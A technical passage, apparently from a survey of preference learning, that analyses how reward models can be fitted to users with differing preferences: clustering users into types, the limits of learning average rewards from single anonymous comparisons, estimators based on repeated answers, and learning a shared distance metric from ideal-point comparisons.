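Wu and colleagues therefore summarise each user's answers by each item's net wins, the number of comparisons it won minus the number it lost. If a user prefers A to B, B to C and A to D, the net wins are 2 for A, 0 for B and −1 each for C and D. This replaces a mostly empty list of 499,500 pairs with 1,000 numbers. The distance between the types' expected answers stays about the same, while the noise shrinks by a factor of roughly $\sqrt n$, up to logarithmic factors.

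The algorithm then approximates the table of users' net wins by a rank-$k$ matrix, which removes more noise, and groups users with similar rows. Finally, it fits one Bradley–Terry reward to each group, using a different part of the data so that errors in the grouping do not depend on the answers used for the fit.

In the model that Wu and colleagues analyse, the $k$ types are equally large and their rewards are independent random draws. The algorithm misplaces at most a fraction $1/\log N$ of each type, with high probability, if each user makes about

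$$256\,k^2\,\max\!\Big(1,\frac nN\Big)\log n\,\log^2N$$

comparisons. Without the constant and the logarithms, this is 25 comparisons for 10,000 users, 1,000 items and five types. With them, it is 3.7 million, which is more than the number of pairs, so the guarantee is empty at this size. (The noise bound in the proof also contains a higher power of $\log N$ than the theorem does, so the proof may actually require even more.)

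Misplaced users bias the group's fitted reward. If 10 per cent of a group choose an option with probability 0.2 and the rest with probability 0.8, the group chooses it 74 per cent of the time, and the fitted reward difference is 1.05 instead of 1.39, however many users there are. Wu and colleagues bound the relative error in a type's rewards by a multiple of the share of misplaced users or of the usual sampling error, whichever is larger.

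In simulations with 1,200 users and 1,200 items, clustering by net wins needed far fewer comparisons than clustering by raw answers. But the rewards were again independent across types, whereas real types may agree on most questions. Their rewards would then be closer together, making the types harder to separate, and no clustering method can work if all rewards are nearly equal.

The number of types is usually unknown as well. In another simulation, with 120 users who each made about 360 comparisons, assuming too few types gave large errors because the fit merged different types. Assuming slightly too many did little harm, but assuming far too many made the groups so small that their estimates were noisy. Wu and colleagues suggest choosing the number at which adding another type changes the estimates least.

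Net wins can only be counted over a fixed list of items. For new text, a natural equivalent would be to subtract the rejected response's features from the chosen response's in each of a user's comparisons, then add up the differences. If the features are one indicator per item, this sum is exactly the vector of net wins, but the guarantee does not cover general features.

### Choosing the groups by likelihood

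Park and colleagues cluster users in a feature-based model. They first estimate the shared basis with the joint fit described earlier. They then choose $k$ weight vectors and assign each user to the one that makes that user's answers most probable:

$$\max_{w_1,\dots,w_k}\;\sum_{u=1}^{N}\;\max_{h\le k}\;\log P\big(\text{answers of }u\mid w_h\big).$$

Their theorem bounds the average gap between a target policy and the policy that a user's group receives. Apart from a smaller term, the bound is

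$$c\,\kappa\left(\frac{\log(2k/q)+rk\log(m/r)}{m}+\frac{r\,\xi^2\kappa^2\log(\mathcal N/q)}{Nm}+D^2\right)^{1/4}.$$

Here $D$ measures how much users' preferences differ from those of their own groups. Adding groups reduces $D$ but increases the first term, a trade-off between bias and variance. If $D$ is negligible, halving the bound takes 16 times as much data because of the fourth root, whereas halving the same researchers' bound for personalised rewards takes four times as much.

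More importantly, the first term depends on the number of comparisons per user, not the total. With five factors, five groups and 50 comparisons per user, $rk\log(m/r)/m$ is 1.15, while the corresponding term for personalised rewards, $r/m$, is 0.1. The theorem therefore does not show that grouping helps users who have given few comparisons, which was the reason for grouping them. It also keeps the demanding sample-size condition from the personalised case and requires the data to cover the responses of every possible policy, not just the target policy.

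Park and colleagues attribute the slower rate mainly to their proof, which has to cover every possible assignment of users. But part of the dependence on $m$ is real. Suppose every user is indifferent between cautious and bold responses and makes five such comparisons. If we sort users into two groups by their majority answer, one group will have chosen the cautious response 69 per cent of the time and the other 31 per cent. The method then finds two types when there is only one, and recruiting more users doesn't correct this.

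### Expectation–maximisation

We can avoid this particular error by not forcing every user into a single group. Expectation–maximisation (EM) starts with a guess at the types' rewards and shares, then repeats two steps. The first computes the probability that user $u$ belongs to type $h$:

$$\gamma_{uh}=\frac{p_h L_{uh}}{\sum_{h'}p_{h'}L_{uh'}},$$

where $L_{uh}$ is the probability of the user's answers under type $h$. The second step refits each type's reward to all the comparisons, weighting those of user $u$ by $\gamma_{uh}$, and updates the shares. If the types choose an option with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 and are equally common, a user who chose it three times out of four belongs to the first type with probability 94 per cent. That user's answers therefore count mostly, but not entirely, towards the first type's reward.

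In *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024), Chakraborty and colleagues use EM to learn a reward for each type, then look for a policy that serves the worst-off type as well as possible. Park and colleagues also use a version of EM for their clustering in practice.

When the second step finds the best fit, no round lowers the likelihood, but EM can still stop at a solution far from the best one. For example, if all types start with the same reward, every user's probabilities equal the types' shares, every type receives the same fit, and the algorithm never separates them. The usual remedy is to try several starting points, but this can still miss the best solution.

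Assigning each user entirely to the most probable type brings back the earlier bias. It can also make the next round of assignments worse, because a type that temporarily has only a few users gets a reward based on very little data. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, propose a compromise called leaky EM. It assigns each user to one type, but when estimating a type's reward it also gives a small weight to the answers of users outside that type. They prove that a suitable objective never gets worse from one round to the next, but this does not guarantee that the algorithm finds the right groups.

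### Groups versus individual rewards in a robotics study

Kim and colleagues tested the method on simulated walking and running robots. Each of 30 artificial users weighed three qualities, such as stability and energy efficiency, and labelled short movements as good or bad. Each label is a single bit, as a comparison would be.

The first test measured how well different methods grouped users with similar true weights after 50 labels each. The silhouette score is close to 1 when groups are compact and well separated, and close to 0 when they overlap:

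| Number of groups | Best method that summarises each user first | Leaky EM |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.27 | 0.54 |

The difference is largest with five groups, even though the best alternatives had access to the three true qualities and leaky EM did not. Kim and colleagues' explanation is that the alternatives summarise each user's few labels before grouping the noisy results, while leaky EM combines similar users' labels as it learns the rewards.

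In a second test, with 50 or 100 labels per user, the researchers trained one policy per group. With three or five groups and no added noise, these policies satisfied users better than methods that learned a separate reward for each user, both on average and among the worst-off 30 per cent, in all four simulated environments. The advantage largely persisted when they altered 16 or 28 per cent of the labels.

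The leak itself had a smaller effect. On a scale from 0 to 1, it raised average satisfaction by 0.01 to 0.03, and satisfaction among the worst-off 30 per cent by 0.01 to 0.12. It helped less reliably without the method's pretrained representation of movements. In one environment without that representation, adding the leak reduced average satisfaction from 0.68 to 0.64.

Grouping helped even though its assumption was false, since the artificial users had continuous weights rather than types. The study shows that grouping can be better than some individual methods when data are scarce. It did not test a low-rank model that estimates three weights per user on a good shared basis, so it does not show that grouping is better than the low-rank models described earlier.

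### Types or continuous weights

Assuming that users fall into types restricts the weights of the low-rank model to $k$ different values. The consequences of fitting the wrong model depend on whether this assumption is true.

If users really do fall into types but we fit continuous weights, a model with $k$ factors can represent the types exactly, but it needs more data from each user. In the example with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, if we know the types' rewards, 20 comparisons place 99.8 per cent of users in the right type and so predict their choice probabilities almost perfectly. If we estimate a reward difference for each user from the same 20 comparisons, the standard error is about 0.56. For a user whose true probability is 0.8, an estimate one standard error too low or too high gives a probability of 0.70 or 0.87.

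Now suppose weights are continuous, but we fit types. With one factor and weights spread evenly between −1 and 1, the best two types have weights of −½ and ½. Even if we assign every user correctly, the mean squared error is 1/12. Estimating each user's weight separately from $m$ comparisons has an error of about $5/m$ when the factor differences have variance 1, so it becomes more accurate than using two types after about 60 comparisons at the latest. With fewer comparisons, two types may do better.

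The error from using types becomes harder to reduce as the number of factors grows. Dividing each weight's range into four intervals cuts the squared error to a sixteenth of its value with a single type. This takes four types for one factor but 1,024 for five independent factors, and we would have to learn all of them from the data.

Types have an advantage for users with few comparisons partly because they are judged against a weak alternative. If we know how weights vary in the population, we can use that distribution as a prior and predict with a user's average weights given their answers. No other estimate, including one based on types, has a lower expected squared error. Types are most useful when we cannot estimate the population's distribution well, or when a developer can train and check only a few policies.

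A model that divides users into types can predict well even when users don't fall into types, so good predictions do not show that types exist. In the one-factor example, the weights are spread evenly, yet using two types instead of a single reward reduces the mean squared error from 1/3 to 1/12.

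## What one comparison per user cannot reveal

We need several comparisons from each person to place users in types or estimate their weights. Often a developer has only one per person, or has many but no record of who made which. These two situations are equivalent, because a name that appears only once doesn't link one comparison to another.

In the three-option example from the first section, half the users rank A over B over C and the other half rank them in reverse, so every pair of options ties in the pooled data. As Zhong and colleagues point out, a single reward fitted to these data cannot identify B as the compromise. Sampling noise or an arbitrary tie-break may select A or C, each of which is the least favourite option of half the users. If we know which group made each comparison, we can learn the two rewards separately, and B is then the option that maximises both the worse-off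 group's reward and the product of the two groups' rewards.

All three options have the same average reward, so the ambiguity does not matter to a developer who only wants to maximise the average. But in some other populations, single comparisons favour an option with a lower average reward than another option.

### A majority for the worse option

Suppose 60 per cent of users prefer A to B by 2 units of reward, and 40 per cent prefer B to A by 4. B's average reward is 0.4 higher than A's. But A's supporters choose A 88 per cent of the time and B's supporters choose A 2 per cent of the time, so A wins 53.6 per cent of single comparisons.

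A population in which everyone prefers A by 0.14 has the same win rate, even though A is better in this population and B is better in the other. If each user answers only once, no method can tell the two populations apart, however many users there are. A Bradley–Terry reward fits both perfectly because there is only one win rate to match, so a good fit is not evidence that the ranking is right.

The possible error depends on how strong preferences can be. Suppose no user's reward difference exceeds 4. If 40 per cent of users prefer A by 4 and 60 per cent prefer B by 1.54, each option wins half the comparisons, but A is better on average by 0.68. This is the largest average difference possible with an even split under that limit. If no difference exceeds 1, the largest is only 0.02, which occurs when 34 per cent prefer A by 1 and 66 per cent prefer B by 0.49. Single comparisons are therefore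 a poor guide to the average when some people care much more than others, but a good one when everyone's preferences are mild.

### What a single fitted reward recovers

With more than two options, a single reward usually cannot match all the win rates. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell showed in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that such a reward ranks responses by Borda count, a score from voting theory. A response's Borda count here is the probability that a random user prefers it to another response drawn at random from the dataset.

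Shirali and colleagues restate the result and prove it. With unlimited data, the fitted reward $\hat r$ satisfies

$$\mathbb E_{y'}\big[\sigma(\hat r(y)-\hat r(y'))\big]=\text{Borda}(y)$$

for every response $y$, because otherwise a small change in $\hat r(y)$ would improve the fit. The left-hand side increases with $\hat r(y)$, so a response with a higher Borda count has a higher fitted reward. The argument assumes that the reward of each response can take any value. A reward that is linear in a few features may not be flexible enough to satisfy all the equations.

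If all users have the same reward, the Borda ranking agrees with it. If they differ, the ranking of two responses can depend on a third that nobody likes best. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, two equally common types have these rewards:

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Type B | 3 | 9 | 2 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 2 |
| Borda count without response 3 | 0.499 | 0.501 | |
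| Borda count with response 3 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.34 |

Response 2 has the highest average with or without response 3. But adding response 3 puts response 1 ahead, because both types prefer response 1 to response 3, while type A prefers response 3 to response 2.

Pukdee and colleagues describe the same fit in another way, which shows why the sampling of pairs matters. With unlimited data, a Bradley–Terry fit minimises the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of mismatch between probabilities) between the actual and fitted win rates, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the dataset. These weights matter only when no reward matches every win rate, in which case they determine which pairs the fit gets wrong.

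Shirali and colleagues tested for this sensitivity in 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center opinion surveys, using rewards estimated for groups of respondents. Changing how often each answer option served as an alternative could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top option for 136. For half of the 306, moving less than 23 per cent of the sampling probability was enough to change the ranking. These rates may not carry over to language models, because the respondents chose from lists of answers instead of comparing texts, but they suggest that the problem also occurs outside constructed examples.

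### The premises of the impossibility results

Proposition 5.1 of Shirali and colleagues states that no method can learn the ranking by average reward from anonymous comparisons. Its premises are:

- A random user makes each comparison, and the dataset does not identify the user.
- There are at least two responses and two user types.
- The probability of a choice changes continuously with the reward difference.
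- The method must work for all possible user rewards, however large.
- The amount of data it needs may depend on the average rewards, but not on how users differ from the average.

The method does not even have to be reliable. It only has to beat random guessing by some fixed margin.

One of their proofs multiplies everyone's rewards by 10 and adds indifferent users until only a tenth of the population has any preference. In the 60–40 example, 6 per cent of users then prefer A by 20, 4 per cent prefer B by 40, and 90 per cent are indifferent. B is still better by 0.4 on average, but A's win rate falls to 51 per cent, or to 50.1 per cent with a factor of 100. As the factor grows, the answers in a dataset of fixed size become almost indistinguishable from coin tosses. A successful method would therefore have to rank B first more than half the time when given coin tosses. By the same argument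 for a population in which A is better, it would also have to rank A first more than half the time on the same data, which is a contradiction.

This proof concerns the amount of data, so it does not contradict the earlier theorem that pooled win rates identify almost all populations of two types when there are at least five items. The proof also relies on a few users having enormous rewards. Limiting the rewards would block it, but the tied populations above show that the average would still not be identifiable.

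Another proof, inspired by work of Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, needs no extreme rewards. An option can win two thirds of its comparisons because everyone chooses it 67 per cent of the time, or because half the users choose it 97 per cent of the time and the other half 37 per cent. Its average reward advantage is 0.69 in the first case and 1.41 in the second. If half the population favours B as in the first case and the other half favours A as in the second, A and B win equally often, but A's average reward is higher by 0.36.

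Shirali and colleagues also connect the problem to Arrow's theorem, a classic result about voting. A method that could rank every pair by average reward would give a voting rule that treats each pair separately and almost always produces a consistent ranking. A robust version of Arrow's theorem shows that such a rule must nearly always follow a single voter, but ranking by average reward does not.

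Aiyer and Shao credit Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang's *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) with the corresponding result for users who each make one comparison. The result does not depend on anonymity. In Aiyer and Shao's version, the rewards are bounded, their scale is known, and the number of users can be arbitrarily large. The remaining premise is that nothing connects a user's rewards to other users' rewards or to the same user's rewards on other tasks.

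### What information about annotators restores

Shirali and colleagues ask how much a developer can gain by recording information about the annotators. They focus on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without first fitting a separate reward model.

The least demanding method uses pairs of comparisons by the same person. These reveal how much users disagree, which no amount of anonymous data can reveal to a method that minimises a sum of losses, one for each comparison. Let $p_u$ be the probability that user $u$ chooses A over B, and let $v$ be its variance across users. If $\bar\delta$ is the average reward difference and $V$ is the variance of users' reward differences, a Taylor expansion gives

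$$P(A\succ B)\;\approx\;\sigma(\bar\delta)+\tfrac12\,\sigma''(\bar\delta)\,V,\qquad V\approx\frac{v}{\sigma'(\bar\delta)^2}.$$

Ordinary DPO uses only the first term. For the Bradley–Terry model, the right-hand side simplifies to $\sigma(\bar\delta)-v\sinh\bar\delta$. To estimate $v$, Shirali and colleagues train a model to jointly predict a person's answers to two questions, then give it the same question for both inputs. If this model generalises well, nobody has to answer a question twice.

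The correction is only approximate. In the 60–40 example, $v$ is 0.179, and the equation has the solution $\bar\delta=-1.39$. This correctly favours B but is more than three times the true difference of −0.4. Gradient training that starts from a difference of zero would not find this solution. It would move towards A and stop at about 0.69, the positive difference at which the formula comes closest to the observed win rate. The correction worked better in a simulation by Shirali and colleagues with three user types, where it made the policy favour the same responses as the optimal policy.

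At the other extreme, a representative of every type answers every question. Suppose there are $k$ equally common types with reward differences $\delta_1,\dots,\delta_k$. Since $\sigma(z)/\sigma(-z)=e^z$, the odds that all representatives choose A instead of all choosing B are

$$\prod_{h=1}^{k}\frac{\sigma(\delta_h)}{\sigma(-\delta_h)}=\exp\Big(\sum_{h=1}^{k}\delta_h\Big).$$

The unanimous answers therefore follow a Bradley–Terry model with $k$ times the average reward difference. If we fit the model to these answers alone and divide the estimated difference by $k$, the result converges to the average reward difference as the data grow.

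The method discards most answers. Suppose five representatives stand for the 60–40 population, with three preferring A by 2 and two preferring B by 4. When all five agree, they correctly favour B, choosing it 88 per cent of the time. But they agree on only about one question in 540, so the method needs about 2,700 answers to get one unanimous result.

A broad class of direct methods cannot avoid this waste. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, a loss can find the optimal policy only if it ignores every question on which the representatives disagree. The theorem covers losses that depend on the prompt and responses only through the probabilities that the trained model and the reference model assign to them. A developer can use all the data by learning a reward for each type, averaging these rewards and relabelling the comparisons to match the average. This takes more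 training and storage, and enough data to learn the individual rewards.

In an experiment with Llama-3 8B, Shirali and colleagues simulated three types of user who liked long, short or medium-length text. They sampled the three types' answers to each question repeatedly until all three agreed. Training on these unanimous answers raised a reward model's agreement with the true average ranking from 89.6 to 93.9 per cent, and DPO's from 67.4 to 71.7 per cent. But real annotators would have to supply the extra answers, so the experiment does not show an improvement for the same labelling effort.

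### What repeated answers reveal

Suppose each user in the 60–40 example answers the same question twice. Both answers favour A for 46.6 per cent of users. If everyone preferred A by 0.14, the figure would be only 28.7 per cent, so the second answer distinguishes the two populations.

A second answer from each user doesn't settle the ranking in every case. In the tied population, 40 per cent of users prefer A by 4 and 60 per cent prefer B by 1.54. Its mirror image swaps A and B. In both populations, 41 per cent of users choose A twice and 41 per cent choose B twice, so a third answer is needed to tell them apart. It does so because 38 per cent of users in the original population choose A three times and 33 per cent choose B three times, while the mirror image reverses these figures.

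Aiyer and Shao explain the general pattern. If a user chooses A with probability $p$, a particular sequence of $m$ answers containing $W$ choices of A has probability $p^W(1-p)^{m-W}$, which is a polynomial in $p$ of degree $m$. Its average over users depends only on the first $m$ moments of $p$, which are the averages of $p,p^2,\dots,p^m$. But the average reward difference is the average of $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is not a polynomial. Two populations can therefore have the same first $m$ moments but opposite rankings, and adding users does not help distinguish them.

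For $m$ answers per user, Aiyer and Shao construct two such populations whose average reward differences are equal in size and opposite in sign. If no user's reward difference exceeds $R$, the size of each average is at least

$$\frac{2}{k}\tanh\!\Big(\frac R4\Big)^{k},$$

where $k$ is the smallest odd number greater than $m$. With $R=4$, this is 0.29 for one or two answers, 0.10 for three or four and 0.04 for five or six. With $R=1$, it is already below 0.001 for three answers.

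### How many repeats are enough

Aiyer and Shao use these results to study ranking language models by average reward. In their setting, a context is one user with one task, and in each context the user compares the same two models $m$ times. Let $\varepsilon$ be the smallest difference in average reward between any two models. Because the hidden average shrinks exponentially as $m$ grows, ranking the models requires at least on the order of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ repeats per context when $R$ is fixed. They prove that this order is also sufficient, though not for the most obvious method.

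The obvious method estimates the reward difference in each context by maximum likelihood, clips the estimates to the possible range and averages them. Clipping introduces a bias. Suppose differences lie between −1 and 1, and a user's true difference is 1. Clipping lowers estimates above 1 to 1 but leaves those below 1 unchanged, so after $m$ repeats the average estimate is too low by an amount of order $1/\sqrt m$, or about 0.09 when $m = 100$. If a third of users prefer A by 1 and the rest prefer B by ½, the options are equally good on average, but with 100 repeats the method puts B ahead by about 0.03. Adding users does not remove this bias, so the method needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ repeats per context to reduce the error to $\varepsilon$.

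Removing the cut-off creates another problem. If a user chooses A in $W$ out of $m$ comparisons, the unrestricted estimate is $\log\frac{W}{m-W}$, which is infinite when all the answers agree. Aiyer and Shao replace it with

$$H_W-H_{m-W},\qquad H_j=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1j,\quad H_0=0.$$

The harmonic number $H_j$ grows like $\log j$ plus a constant. The constants cancel in the difference, so the new estimate is close to the old one when both options win often. The new estimate also stays finite when one option never wins.

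The reason for choosing harmonic numbers is that they make the bias easy to control. The true reward difference can be written as an infinite series:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\sum_{j=1}^{\infty}\frac{p^j-(1-p)^j}{j}.$$

Here $p^j$ is the probability that A wins $j$ comparisons in a row. For $j\le m$, an unbiased estimate of it is the share of size-$j$ subsets of the $m$ answers in which A wins every time. Dividing each share by $j$ and summing gives $H_m-H_{m-W}$. The same calculation for B gives $H_m-H_W$, and subtracting it gives the formula above. The expected estimate is the first $m$ terms of the series, so its bias is the sum of the missing terms, and this sum shrinks exponentially as $m$ grows.

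The rate depends strongly on the strength of preferences. For the 60–40 example, the expected estimates are:

| Answers per user | Expected advantage of A |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.03 |
| 20 | −0.11 |
| 50 | −0.30 |
| Unlimited | −0.40 |

Even with unlimited users, each user must give 12 answers before the correct option ranks first. B's supporters choose B 98 per cent of the time, so most of them answer B every time, and a short run of identical answers does not show how strong their preference is.

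Another method keeps the cut-off but then converts each estimate with a lookup table, whose entries are chosen so that the expected result is within $\varepsilon/8$ of the true value for every possible reward difference. This method also needs only on the order of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ repeats. But some entries can be very large, so its guarantee requires more contexts than the harmonic method's, which requires on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$.

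### A few users who answer many times

The logarithmic requirement applies to the largest number of repeats in any context, not the average. Aiyer and Shao's randomised method takes advantage of this. For each context, it draws a number of answers $K$ with

$$P(K\ge j)=\frac{\rho^{\,j-1}}{j},$$

up to a maximum of order $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. It then estimates the first $K$ terms of the series and divides the $j$-th term by $P(K\ge j)$. Later terms appear in fewer contexts but get more weight when they do, so the expected estimate is the same as if every user had given the maximum number of answers.

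If reward differences are at most 1, Aiyer and Shao's choice of $\rho$ is about 0.87. Then 57 per cent of contexts require one answer, and about 3 per cent require ten or more if the maximum is that high. The average is at most 2.3 answers per context, no matter how small $\varepsilon$ is. A version without a maximum does not require $\varepsilon$ in advance, but it sets no limit on how many questions a user may be asked.

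Aiyer and Shao tested the methods on simulated populations, including some based on LM Arena votes. For the LM Arena populations, they grouped prompts into 30 clusters and estimated the performance of five language models in each. The obvious method needed many more repeats when preferences varied more or the mix of tasks was unfavourable, while the other three were hardly affected. In a separate test with gaps from 0.06 down to 0.002, the randomised method averaged between 1 and 2.24 answers per context.

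All the answers were simulated, so the tests could not check the assumption that repeated answers are independent. A person who remembers a question will probably give the same answer again. If everyone in the population that prefers A by 0.14 repeated their first answer, both answers would favour A 53.6 per cent of the time instead of 28.7 per cent. An analyst would then conclude that users had strong and conflicting preferences. Asking each user about different pairs would avoid the problem, but we can combine these answers only if we know how the rewards are related, for example through a shared basis.

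LM Arena averages fewer than three votes per user, which would be compatible with the randomised scheme, but these votes are usually about different prompts and different pairs of models. To use the scheme, the website would have to ask some users about the same pair many times.

### When one choice per person is enough

Econometricians face a similar problem when they observe only one purchase per shopper. In *The Random Coefficients Logit Model Is Identified* (2012), Fox, Kim, Ryan and Bajari prove that such data can determine the whole distribution of tastes in a population. They assume that product characteristics vary continuously and that each shopper's utility is a weighted sum of those characteristics.

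The average shows most simply why this helps. Suppose A and B in the 60–40 example differ by one unit of a single feature, and users also compare responses that differ by a smaller amount $t$. If rewards are linear, A's supporters prefer the response with more of the feature by $2t$, and B's supporters prefer the other by $4t$. Near zero, $\sigma(z)$ is approximately $\tfrac12+\tfrac z4$, so the average difference per unit is about four times the win rate's distance from 50 per cent, divided by $t$:

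| Feature difference $t$ | Win rate of the response with more of the feature | Implied average per unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.6% | 0.14 |
| ½ | 48.6% | −0.11 |
| ¼ | 48.1% | −0.30 |
| 0.1 | 49.0% | −0.38 |

As the responses become more similar, the implied average approaches the true value of −0.4, even though each user answers only once, but the estimate also becomes noisier. At $t=0.1$, it takes about 40,000 comparisons to reduce the standard error of the implied average to 0.1. The method also relies on people responding to small differences in proportion to their size. If users don't notice a difference of 0.1 and choose at random, the implied average is zero.

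If the weights are bounded, how the win rate changes with $t$ also determines the averages of the weight's third, fifth and higher odd powers. It does not determine the averages of the even powers, because the expansion of $\sigma(z)-\tfrac12$ contains only odd powers. Choices between two responses can therefore leave part of the distribution undetermined, as in the earlier example of jokes and footnotes, where opposite tastes were equally common. We could rule out such cases by assuming, for example, that every user gives accuracy a positive weight, because a taste and its exact opposite could not then both occur.

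The argument drops the assumption that a user's rewards for different responses are unrelated. With linear rewards, choices between similar responses provide information about the preference between A and B. But linearity alone does not avoid Proposition 5.1, because a tiny share of users could have enormous weights while the rest are indifferent. A known limit on the weights rules this out because it determines how small $t$ must be for the approximation to hold.

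Even if we know the whole distribution of rewards, we don't know any individual's reward, because the distribution describes only how common each taste is. A user's one answer adds at most one bit of information about their reward. In the 60–40 example, a user who chose A is one of A's supporters with probability 99 per cent, and a user who chose B is one of B's with probability 85 per cent. These probabilities are high because there are only two types of user and they have strong, opposite preferences. If users' weights on a factor instead follow a standard normal distribution, one comparison of responses that differ by one unit on that factor reduces the expected squared error of a user's estimated weight by only about 17 per cent. If the weights on other factors are independent of this one, the answer provides no information about them.

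## Learning what is shared when individuals are out of reach

If each user answers several comparisons, but fewer than there are unknowns in that user's reward, we can't recover the individual rewards. We may still be able to learn what the users have in common. If that gives us a shared basis, we would only need to estimate the weights for each new user. Two results seem to conflict on whether this is possible. In one, users who each answer no more comparisons than there are features reveal nothing about the shared part of the model, no matter how many users there are. In the other, two comparisons per user are enough to learn it.

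### A common distance and personal ideals

The negative result concerns the ideal-point model, which dates back to Coombs (1950) and which we saw in PAL. In this model, a user prefers whichever of two items has features closer to a personal ideal, $q_u$. Massimino and Davenport (2018) point out in *As you like it* that too much of a feature can then be as undesirable as too little. A user might want more detail only up to a point, whereas a linear reward must rise or fall steadily with detail.

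All users measure distance in the same way, by $\|z\|_M^2=z^{\top}Mz$, where $M$ is a symmetric $d$-by-$d$ matrix with positive eigenvalues. Its diagonal entries determine how much each feature matters, and its off-diagonal entries allow features to interact. *Simultaneous Preference and Metric Learning from Paired Comparisons* (Xu and Davenport, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who wants one material in a 50-dollar shoe but may want a different material in a 200-dollar one.

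If we know $M$, we only need to find the user's ideal point. Massimino and Davenport show that locating it to within a distance $\varepsilon$ takes a number of comparisons roughly proportional to $d/\varepsilon$, if users make no mistakes and the items are suitably spread.

If we don't know $M$, we can expand the squared distances, as in PAL:

$$\|x_a-q_u\|_M^2-\|x_b-q_u\|_M^2=x_a^{\top}Mx_a-x_b^{\top}Mx_b+(x_a-x_b)^{\top}v_u,\qquad v_u=-2Mq_u .$$

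The term $q_u^{\top}Mq_u$ cancels because it appears in both distances. The remaining terms are linear in the shared matrix $M$ and the personal vector $v_u$, which makes estimation much easier. Xu and Davenport used this expansion to estimate both for a single user.

### Spreading the cost of the metric

A symmetric matrix has $D=d(d+1)/2$ free entries, so one user alone would have to supply at least $D+d$ measurements. With 1,000 features, this is 501,500. Canal, Mason and colleagues (2022), in *One for All*, show how $N$ users can share the work. They first suppose that each answer reveals the exact difference between the two squared distances. The total number of unknowns is then $D+Nd$, or

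$$d+\frac{D}{N}$$

per user. This is about 2,000 for 500 users and 1,010 for 50,000 users. For some sets of questions, this minimum is also sufficient.

Sharing does not reduce the first term. Identifying $M$ and everyone's $v_u$ requires each user to answer at least $d$ questions with linearly independent feature differences. The questions must also involve at least $D+d+1$ different items, which is over half a million in the example.

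For noisy choices, Canal and colleagues bound the excess loss by a multiple of $\sqrt{(d^2/N+d)/m}$, up to logarithms. The bound improves if $M$ has rank $r$. Every $v_u$ then lies in the span of $M$'s columns, so these columns act as a shared basis. Placing $M$ and all the $v_u$ side by side gives a matrix of rank $r$, and a limit on its nuclear norm leads to a bound of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{rd/N+r}{m}} .$$

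The fraction is the same as in the joint fit of linear rewards. The number of comparisons per user now grows with $r$ instead of $d$, but the result requires on the order of $d^2$ users, which is a million in the example. Canal and colleagues believe on the order of $d$ users would suffice.

They also tested the full-rank method on 48 people's preferences among 37 colours, each described by three features in a colour space designed to match how people perceive differences. Learning a common metric predicted choices much better than using ordinary distance in that space. With fewer than 20 comparisons per person, a common metric also predicted slightly better than a separate metric for each person, but with more data, separate metrics appeared to predict better. This suggests that the respondents did not share exactly the same metric, and that assuming they did was useful mainly because data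 were scarce.

### Why $d$ comparisons per user can reveal nothing

These results are for learning the ideal points along with the metric. In *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons*, Wang, So and Vinayak (2024) ask whether we can learn the metric alone from fewer comparisons. They prove that, for almost every finite set of items, $d$ or fewer comparisons per user contain no information about $M$, even with infinitely many users and comparisons that give the exact difference in distances.

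To see why, take any other metric $M'$. It fits a user's answers if we can find a vector $v'$ such that, for every pair the user compared,

$$(x_a-x_b)^{\top}v'=x_a^{\top}(M-M')x_a-x_b^{\top}(M-M')x_b+(x_a-x_b)^{\top}v_u .$$

These are at most $d$ equations for the $d$ numbers in $v'$. If the feature differences are linearly independent, the equations have a solution for any right-hand sides. If a user compares items in a cycle, such as $a$ with $b$, $b$ with $c$ and $c$ with $a$, one equation is redundant, but both sides sum to zero around the cycle, so the equations remain consistent. Each user has a separate $v'$, so the same argument applies to every user and adding more users doesn't help.

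To illustrate, suppose responses differ only in length, measured in hundreds of words, and $M$ sets how quickly a user's satisfaction falls away from the ideal length. A user compares lengths 1 and 2, and the squared distance from the ideal, weighted by $M$, is 2 greater for length 1 than for length 2. This fits $M=1$ with an ideal length of 2.5, $M=2$ with an ideal of 2, and $M=4$ with an ideal of 1.75. A second comparison, between lengths 2 and 4, would distinguish these possibilities, because they give differences of −2, −8 and −20.

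In general, a user's first $d$ comparisons only determine $v_u$ for each candidate metric $M$, and the next comparison gives an equation for $M$. With suitably chosen pairs, $D$ users who each answer $d+1$ comparisons can therefore determine the metric.

### Items in low-dimensional subspaces

The proof no longer works if the compared items lie in a subspace of dimension $k$ smaller than $d$. Feature differences then have only $k$ independent directions, so a user's answers begin to constrain the metric after $k$ comparisons. The user's ideal point need not lie in the subspace. When someone chooses between places on a flat map, an ideal point above the map has the same effect as the point on the map directly below it. Wang and colleagues show that an equivalent point in the subspace exists for any metric of this kind.

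They therefore propose a two-step method. The first step uses comparisons within each subspace to learn the metric on that subspace. If the columns of $A_j$ are an orthonormal basis of subspace $j$, this gives the matrix $A_j^{\top}MA_j$. The second step combines these matrices by solving linear equations for $M$.

With exact measurements, the method succeeds under two conditions, both of which are also necessary. The items in each subspace must vary enough to determine the metric there. The matrices $xx^{\top}$, for all vectors $x$ in the subspaces, must also span the space of symmetric $d$-by-$d$ matrices. Since a subspace of dimension $k$ reveals at most $k(k+1)/2$ entries' worth of information, the second condition can require a great many subspaces. For 1,000 features, the minimum numbers are:

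| Dimension of each subspace | Comparisons per user | Subspaces |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 500,500 |
| 5 | 6 | 33,367 |
| 50 | 51 | 393 |
| 100 | 101 | 100 |

Asking each user very few questions is thus possible only if the items fall into thousands of small groups, each with its own subspace. Topics or task types might provide some structure of this kind, but Wang and colleagues did not test this on real features.

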